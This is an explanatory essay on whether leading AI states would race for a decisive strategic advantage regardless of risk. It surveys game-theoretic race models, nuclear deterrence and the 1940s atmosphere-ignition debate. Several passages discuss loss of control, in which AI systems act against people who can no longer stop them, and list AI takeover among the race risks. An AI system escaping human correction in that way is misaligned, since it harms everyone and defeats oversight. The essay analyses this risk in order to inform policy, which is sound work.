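# Would leading AI states pursue a decisive strategic advantage regardless of risk?

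## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and what "regardless of risk" means

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of "technological and other advantages" that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outthink people, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. The idea reached American policy debate in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligent AI would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Critics answer that competing for this advantage could lead to war between nuclear powers, or leave everyone at the mercy of machines that nobody can stop.

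People disagree about whether the United States or China would pursue a decisive advantage even if the attempt risked catastrophe. Some expect that they would, because the prize looks so large and the thought of a rival holding it is so frightening. Others expect disbelief, caution, rivals or domestic politics to hold them back.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though some writers require it to match the most competent humans in every domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. An intelligence explosion is very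 fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors, which in turn improve theirs.

Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, discusses it in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He observes that developers find it easier and easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to make sure that the systems care. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe and provoke a response. If the United States speeds up AI development because it fears falling behind, China may see this as a bid for supremacy and speed up too.

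### Staying ahead, being first, and dominating

"Winning" in AI can mean different things. A government may want to stay ahead of its rival, with better models, bigger companies and better-equipped forces. It may want to reach AGI first, whatever follows. Or it may want to dominate all rivals, and only this last aim is the pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a race has a defined goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. By their definition, a country races to AGI when its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to get there first. Its priorities are then to avoid any rule that would slow its own developers and to slow down its competitors. A country that merely expects and wants large benefits from AI is not racing in this sense. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for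 a race in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Many official statements about leadership in AI are much vaguer.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that advocates of a race tend to treat as one. Someone could agree that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, but doubt that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment. Someone who accepts both claims could still think the attempt is a bad bet, because China would react by starting a similar project or, in the extreme case, by striking first. He notes that advocates usually argue about whether racing is wise and assume the rest.

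Mateusz also stresses how much it takes to dominate others. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but he judges that it failed in all three. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have kept outsiders away with Stone Age technology, often by violence. This example is weaker because outsiders have little to gain there and have never tried very hard, as he partly concedes. The wars are better evidence that a large lead in power may not be enough for a state to impose its will without more losses and spending than it is willing to accept.

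*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds duration to earlier definitions. It defines a decisive advantage as a state getting its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keeping that position indefinitely. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s doesn't meet this standard because it lasted only four years. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what losing could mean. It defines near-total disempowerment for China as the Communist Party losing power altogether or the country no longer being a great power.

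### How AI is supposed to yield dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a two-step argument for a decisive advantage from its proponents' writings. In the first step, AI systems take over AI research, so human researchers no longer set the pace. The leader's systems, being better, improve faster than anyone else's, so its lead grows. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months could be decisive under these conditions. In the second step, the leader applies its systems to weapons and industry until it can easily disarm its opponents. It could then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

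Anyone who wants to dominate China or the United States has to overcome nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy cities after being attacked (strategists call this a secure second strike) is hard to coerce, however far behind it is in other respects. Most proposed routes to dominance are therefore ways of getting round the second strike. The political scientist James Fearon reviews them in his chapter of the Perry World House volume. He thinks AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

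Cyber operations are the newest of the routes. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes an imagined "wonder weapon" that bypasses cyber defences and disables the enemy's command systems, so that no launch order gets through. Fearon replies that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more rigorously. They could protect the remaining radio links by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. An attack on command systems also does only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it immediately with a physical strike or the overthrow of the government.

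Other writers worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers by searching sensor data. The attacker would then have to destroy all of them at about the same time, along with the bombers and any buried weapons. That would take thousands of steps that no one can rehearse under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the probability of success. The defender can also add decoys. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the defender could move them to lakes. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

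The third hope is missile defence. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon replies that the other side could send missiles whose paths change at random, surround them with decoys, or give up on missiles and smuggle small bombs into the country, as traffickers do with drugs. He notes that worry about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

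That leaves the slower route, through research and growth, where no single weapon matters much. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI agents change the economics of discovery. Making ten thousand attempts at a hard scientific problem used to cost too much. With cheap agents, it makes sense even if each attempt has a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. Advantage then depends more on computing power and energy than on scarce experts. Fearon doesn't dispute that growth could be enormous, but he points out that nuclear forces make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, he says, conflicts between great powers were wrestling matches, which the stronger side won. Now they resemble auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a weaker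 side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

Fearon's most persuasive point is about confidence. A leader considering a disarming strike would have to risk the country's cities on an untested operation. His argument is less persuasive about time, because countermeasures work only once they are built, and he grants that how fast and how well a state responds depends on its politics and organisation. Brundage expects the strategic situation to change within weeks or months. Fearon also makes an explicit exception for AI that could control minds, which he treats as a problem of another order. Rendall and colleagues challenge this sort of gap by noting that people before modern medicine could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Fearon fairly replies that useful policy discussion becomes hard if one may credit AGI with any power that physics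 allows. The only rational course would then be to try to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, and racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, since nobody could be trusted with them. This is a reason to set such powers aside when discussing policy, but it doesn't make them unlikely.

### Rivals close behind

Even if very advanced AI could defeat a nuclear-armed country whose AI was generations older, the leading country would still need to get generations ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put this in terms of capability levels. A country at level 30 may be able to dominate one at level 15 but do little to one at level 29. Proponents of racing, however, seem to imagine some level at which AI beats everything below it, including the level just before.

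Getting that far ahead could be hard. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, in which case the leader must work harder for each advance than the follower does to catch up. Followers can also train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People who study this generally put AI companies at level two or three. A government that stole the leader's model, and had the skill to run and improve it, could quickly eliminate much of the lead. If theft failed, a government could resort to sabotage or missiles.

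The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone stole the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in control of the systems, and the faster and less cautiously a country builds them, the more likely it is that nobody will. They don't regard any of this as conclusive, since gains in algorithmic efficiency might compound and AI might help companies protect their models. Their paper dates from 2025. In October 2026, writing with Rendall, they think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. That makes a large lead somewhat easier to imagine, though it doesn't make espionage any harder.

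So it remains unclear whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion. What governments do may depend more on what their leaders believe about this than on the truth. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants played out an American response to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, which would be just as dangerous if it were mistaken.

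### Disbelief, confidence and knowing acceptance

If a government pushes frontier AI forward at full speed while prominent scientists warn of catastrophe, its leader could have any of at least three states of mind. Outsiders can't tell which from the pace alone, even if it looks reckless to them.

The leader may not believe the warnings. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it or experience with it. They argue that this disbelief makes a preventive attack (an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) less likely, because hardly anyone would go to war with a nuclear power over a programme that seems harmless. But it also makes governments underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. People who doubt the risk often also doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage. Amadori and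 colleagues describe a broad school of thought whose members expect AI to take over much human work without bringing either military supremacy or extinction. A leader who holds this view isn't seeking a decisive advantage, even if they want very much to stay ahead in AI.

Another leader believes the danger is real but manageable. According to Amadori and colleagues, this confidence is central to the case for dominance, since a country gains nothing from a superintelligence it cannot control. Aschenbrenner, for example, argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. OpenAI showed similar confidence in 2023, when it gave a team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024. Such confidence may be justified, but Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success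 with early systems could breed complacency, much as the long absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

Another kind of leader thinks the danger is large, has no good plan for it, and goes ahead anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They are predicting how officials could come to reason, and don't report that any official has reasoned this way. Fear of the rival's supremacy would be enough to motivate such a leader, even one who isn't power-hungry.

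In the strict sense, a state pursues a decisive advantage regardless of risk only if its leaders know about the risk and accept it. Even then, "regardless" is a matter of degree, because a leader who would accept a 2 percent chance of catastrophe but refuse a 20 percent chance is still weighing the risk. A case in which leaders accepted a risk is therefore stronger evidence the higher they themselves believed the risk to be.

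The distinction matters a good deal for the chances of stopping these leaders, even though a system that nobody can stop does the same harm whatever its sponsors believed. Better evidence of danger might move a leader who disbelieves, and a failed safety test might shake one who is confident. Neither would be news to a leader who has already accepted the risk. Stopping that leader would require changing what they stand to gain or how the rival behaves, for instance through an agreement that both sides can check.

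Real leaders will not fit this distinction neatly. An ambitious leader may come to sincerely disbelieve a risk because it is inconvenient. Leaders may also treat different risks differently. The list in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum includes misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a gradual handover of power to machines and outright AI takeover. A president might dismiss takeover as fantasy while knowingly accepting a higher chance of war.

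### The questions for each case

Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, built a mathematical model of the AGI race in which the choice to accelerate depends on the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk. Those two perceptions are the natural place to start with any real decision. But leaders seldom state them candidly, and so it helps to look as well at what they gave up and whom they listened to. The same four questions apply to every case:

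1. Did the leaders think the prize decisive?
2. How large did they think the risk was?
3. What speed did they give up for safety?
4. Did expert advice change the decision?

The answers have to be read together. Leaders who never took the risk seriously and gave up no speed were disbelievers. Those who took it seriously and accepted real delay to reduce it were at least trying to manage it. The record would support the expectation that states pursue the advantage regardless of risk if leaders thought the prize decisive and the risk large, yet gave up little or no speed and overruled their advisers. Public speeches are poor evidence for any of this, because a leader who promises to "win" may only want to stay ahead. Records of private deliberation, where they exist, are better evidence, and so are delays that required a real sacrifice.

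The cases centre on the United States and China because only these two countries now have AI developers at or near the frontier, although a 2020 count cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Both also have nuclear weapons, so each is the main obstacle to the other's dominance. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among roughly five firms, perhaps as few as two. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet had to decide whether to build superintelligence with the danger plainly in view, so part of the evidence has to come from earlier weapons, where leaders did face such choices and the archives are at least partly open.

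## When racing despite the risk is rational

Suppose a government can either race to build superintelligent AI or build it with care. It scores winning as 1, losing to its rival as 0, and a disaster that hits everyone as −*d*. If it races, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and its chance of winning if no disaster occurs is 70 percent. If it takes care, those chances are 10 percent and 40 percent. With these illustrative numbers, racing has the higher expected score when *d* is less than 2, so a rational government could knowingly double the risk of disaster.

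A racing government wins 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7), so racing is worth 0.56 − 0.2*d*. By the same arithmetic, care is worth 0.36 − 0.1*d*. Racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of victory and 10 to the chance of disaster, so it is the better choice when *d* is below 2.

*d* measures how much worse disaster is than defeat, in units of the gap between defeat and victory. It can be small because a leader doesn't think disaster would be very bad, or because they think defeat would be nearly as bad. A leader who thinks that domination by the rival would be as bad as extinction has a *d* of 0. Another might dread extinction no more than the first but have a *d* of 100, because they think the country could live tolerably in second place. Believing that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore lowers *d*, because it makes losing seem worse.

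Suppose the rival is rushing too, and its system could cause the disaster whatever this government does. The chances of winning are the same as before, and so is the 20 percent risk if the government races, but care now reduces the risk only to 18 percent. Care is worth 0.328 − 0.18*d*, and racing is better for any *d* below 11.6. A government with a *d* of 5 would have held back before but now races, even though its values haven't changed, because holding back removes less of the risk. If the rival reasons the same way, both will race, each taking the other's haste as given.

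An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it, while only the winner enjoys supremacy. This doesn't follow, because a country that shares a disaster still suffers it in full. It can disregard the risk only to the extent that its rival would create it anyway.

### How much safety competitors give up

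Real competitors can choose how careful to be, and each has to guess what the others will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

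A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to a *d* of 0 in the opening example. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a *d* of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

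They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* with *n* teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. If *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two bitter enemies and 80 percent with five.

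The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, so that the greatest possible capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, so private knowledge is dangerous when all the teams are weak, which happens less often than the top two being close together, the condition that makes public knowledge dangerous. Halving the enmity reduces the last two risks to 19 and 23 percent.

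This result counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. But Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it depends on an extreme assumption in the original model, that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. They let luck play a part and vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Under most of the values they try, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is often safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, and this outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close.

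Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the losers' carelessness matters, the greater the overall risk, because losers tend to be laggards, who cut more corners, and everyone has a reason to leave safety work to others, much as countries do with cutting carbon emissions. If a stolen or second-rate superintelligence could escape control as easily as the best one, this version is more realistic than the original.

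In both models, the competitors choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The state that starts behind may catch up with the leader or overtake it.

Whether the laggard cuts corners depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. If it is far behind, it has little to gain from haste. If it is only moderately hostile to the leader, it avoids risky versions of the technology unless it catches up. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and fairly close, because it then has a real chance of winning, but only by taking risks. This may make the leader hurry too. Stafford and his co-authors compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far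 back to win honestly but near enough to win by cheating. The shared risk then falls if the laggard draws level. If they are right, an American policy that keeps a hostile China a short distance behind could make China more reckless than it would be as an equal.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a modest improvement in safety can increase the total risk, because it leads states to use a version of the technology that they would otherwise have left alone. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Governments have traded safety for power before. They recall that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, though he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

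### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), works out when this description is correct. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. They have equal chances if they choose the same pace, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

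The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 1, *B* is 0, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, the left side is 0.2 and the condition is met. Each country then gets 0.5 if both are careful, but a country that accelerates alone gets 0.6. If the other country accelerates, a country gets 0.4 by also accelerating and 0.2 by staying careful. Both therefore accelerate and get 0.4 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had been careful.

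If *c* is 0.3 instead, a country that accelerates alone gets only 0.4, so it would rather stay careful as long as the other does. But if the other accelerates, it still does better by accelerating too (0.2 instead of 0). It is now stable for both to stay careful or for both to accelerate, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a trust dilemma.

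In this model, a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, however large *c* is. This follows from the assumption that one hasty country creates all the danger, so the other's restraint doesn't reduce it. It is the extreme case of the rival's haste in the opening example. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the choices would change if two hasty projects were more dangerous than one, which seems quite likely.

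Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this possibility. In their model a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a country that pauses has none. If the winner takes everything, their scores for victory, defeat and disaster are the same as in the opening example, so their cost of disaster is simply *d*. For two level countries in a race that depends little on luck, their formulas give these results:

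| Cost of disaster (*d*) | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing easier. Doubling the uncertainty in the formulas lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers them.

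In an unequal race, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard continues, because the leader will probably win anyway and has less to gain from haste. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both act alike, it pauses once *d* reaches about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard races until *d* is about 3.6.

The model assumes that a pause removes all of the risk and that a country that pauses can still win, and both assumptions favor pausing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They themselves think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present. Still, their formulas show that a rational country doesn't always have to race when another country does.

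The RAND report also models a version in which countries choose repeatedly between racing and caution until one of them builds AGI. They earn interim returns from ordinary AI, so caution can last if it brings higher returns than racing during that time. Caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. If racing would be tempting in a single round, caution needs an advantage in interim returns nine times as large when the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 50 percent as when it is 10 percent. Countries can also threaten to race for ever if the other side breaks an agreement, but the threat works only if they can detect the breach.

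Some models reach bleaker conclusions because of what they measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so both countries do the minimum. But this measure leaves out disaster, so in the model a country could never have a reason to hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which does include disaster, describes a "suicide region" in which countries race to AGI although the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The region grows as the disaster becomes more severe, because a worse disaster raises the value that AGI must have to be worth building. In this model, however, it doesn't change the value at which fear of the rival makes countries race. That is a strong assumption. In the opening example and in the model of Roussel and colleagues,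 a bad enough disaster does stop a rational government from racing.

If the risk is small enough, racing can leave both sides better off than restraint. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. Governments that faced these payoffs and put the risk at 5 percent would expect to do better if both raced than if both were safe.

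### Can a lead pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. This is also an argument for racing, since the country would first need to build that lead. If China were just behind, the United States couldn't slow down without risking its lead.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (an enmity of 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it is 0.6 ahead, the chance falls to 40 percent. In this model, a larger lead makes the leader choose more safety, and a leader that is far enough ahead takes no risk.

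But the teams in the model start with their leads. A real country has to gain its lead by moving fast, which leaves less time to learn how to control each generation of systems, and it has to protect that lead from theft. The model's leader also gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, so it uses all of its lead for safety. A government that seeks a decisive advantage wants a large margin, and every month it spends on safety reduces that margin. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if a government wants supremacy enough to race for it and is then willing to give some of it up.

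*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the case for racing's assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that a race would then be self-defeating, because a country would have to get past three dangers to win it.

One risk of racing is war, since a rival that understood what was coming could attack before the country finished its project. Rivals that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't attack, but they wouldn't be racing either, so the country would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close, and the country would have no lead that would let it slow down for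 safety. This argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, because the large lead he wants for safety is also what would most frighten China.

Loss of control is the next danger. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. When progress is that fast, methods of control are most likely to fail, and developers have the least time to find new ones. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman claim only that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk of losing control than other people do. They take no position on how likely that loss is.

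Finally, even a system that obeys its owners would give the few people in charge of it great power over their own country, and could make a coup much easier. An American project built quickly and in secret might therefore end democracy at home, even if it was meant to defend democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative scores, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too. They therefore think quite imperfect inspections could support an agreement. But the threshold is low because of the large gap between 10 and 1. In the RAND example with a *c* of 0.3, which is also a trust dilemma, a country needs to be more than 67 percent confident that the other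 will hold back, so a treaty would need much more trust.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to succeed and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders think these outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead, because they prefer a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome to a 20 percent chance. This assumes that *d*, the value of Chinese dominance on a scale where loss of control is 0, equals 0. If China would certainly keep control of its system, and any future without disaster or Chinese dominance scores 1, the United States should go ahead only if *d* is below 0.5.

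The Manhattan trap is a strong argument against someone who accepts the whole case for racing. It has less force against a government that expects gradual progress and wants only to stay ahead, a view that Katzke and Futerman thought still dominated American politics in late 2024. It also does not show that rational states will avoid a race. Two countries in a trust dilemma may both race because neither trusts the other, even if both understand that they would be better off if neither raced.

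### "Better dead than Red"

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could reason about AI in the same way. They warn that if several powers at once accepted a double-digit risk of losing control, they would be playing "global Russian roulette".

Taken literally, the slogan means that *d* is zero or negative. In the opening example, where care carries a 10 percent risk, a government with a *d* of 0 would race even if the chance of disaster was as high as 48 percent. With a *d* of 2 it would accept up to 20 percent, and with a *d* of 10 about 12.5 percent. Accepting a double-digit risk therefore doesn't prove that a government is fanatical, because even one that dreads disaster will accept a good deal of risk if care is itself dangerous. Its values are reflected in how much risk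 it will accept beyond the risk of care.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the temptation to race will be greatest when AI can do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think starting such a process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, but they expect the prospect of a monopoly on power to attract states anyway. They propose deterring such attempts with threats of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a simple model of the US–China contest.

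None of these models can show how leaders value victory, defeat and disaster, or how likely leaders think each one is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. A president or general secretary may believe something quite different. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but according to the RAND paper, different perceptions would change the countries' choices.

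Governments are also made up of people whose interests can differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration competes for re-election every four years, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A leader might worry more about being blamed for losing to China this year than about a disaster that could come after they leave office.

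A decision to race also doesn't reveal a leader's *d* or how risky they believe racing is. Given the chances of winning in the opening example, a leader with a *d* of 1.5 who believes that racing raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 20 percent would race. So would a leader with a *d* of 20 who believes that it raises the risk only from 10 to 11 percent. If scientists convinced the second leader that the true figure was 20 percent, that leader would stop, while the first, who already believes it, would carry on.

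## American nuclear weapons, 1942–1950

Historians can compare the nuclear decisions of the 1940s with what the decision-makers wrote in secret memoranda and diaries. American scientists kept working on the atomic bomb after some of them had feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. President Truman then had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. In January 1950 he went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, although his government's scientific committee had advised against an all-out effort.

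### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley around J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory. They wanted to know whether the heat from a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could make light nuclei fuse in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse, so if the reacting air gained energy faster than it lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

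Oppenheimer took a train to a lake in Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that the two men thought they needed further experiments to rule the danger out, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Meanwhile the physicist Hans Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found the reaction incredibly unlikely and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

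Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in August 1946, in a secret report numbered LA-602. Nitrogen fusion can spread through air only if it heats the air faster than hot electrons radiate the energy away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei did so about as readily as their size allowed, which exaggerates the danger. Losses still exceeded heating at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 at its smallest, just above 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air that much, a bomb would have to split every atom in roughly 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium and split less than one kilogram of it.

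In their report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible. But on the last page they asked for more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses by the time of the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s and found that it fuses less readily than the three had assumed.

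The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but not everyone involved had been equally sure beforehand. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind at Trinity. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime programme, was surprised by how long the flash lasted and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Compton is said to have set a numerical limit on the risk, but the number is poorly attested. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe replied in 1976 that no such probability had ever existed and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 contains no probability, only a comparison of gains and losses of energy.

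Compton's willingness to stop is better attested than Buck's figure of three in a million, because he wrote in his own memoirs that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On the previous section's scale, victory scores 1, defeat 0 and disaster −*d*. Someone who refuses any risk of disaster above three in a million, for a project that makes victory 20 percentage points more likely, has a *d* of about 67,000. If Buck's figure is even roughly right, Compton was extremely unwilling to risk disaster for victory.

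There is no known record that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, knew by the night of the test, when he was annoyed to hear the physicist Enrico Fermi offering bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, complained to The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth. Politicians heard about it after the war, when, according to Time, Bethe assured a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely".

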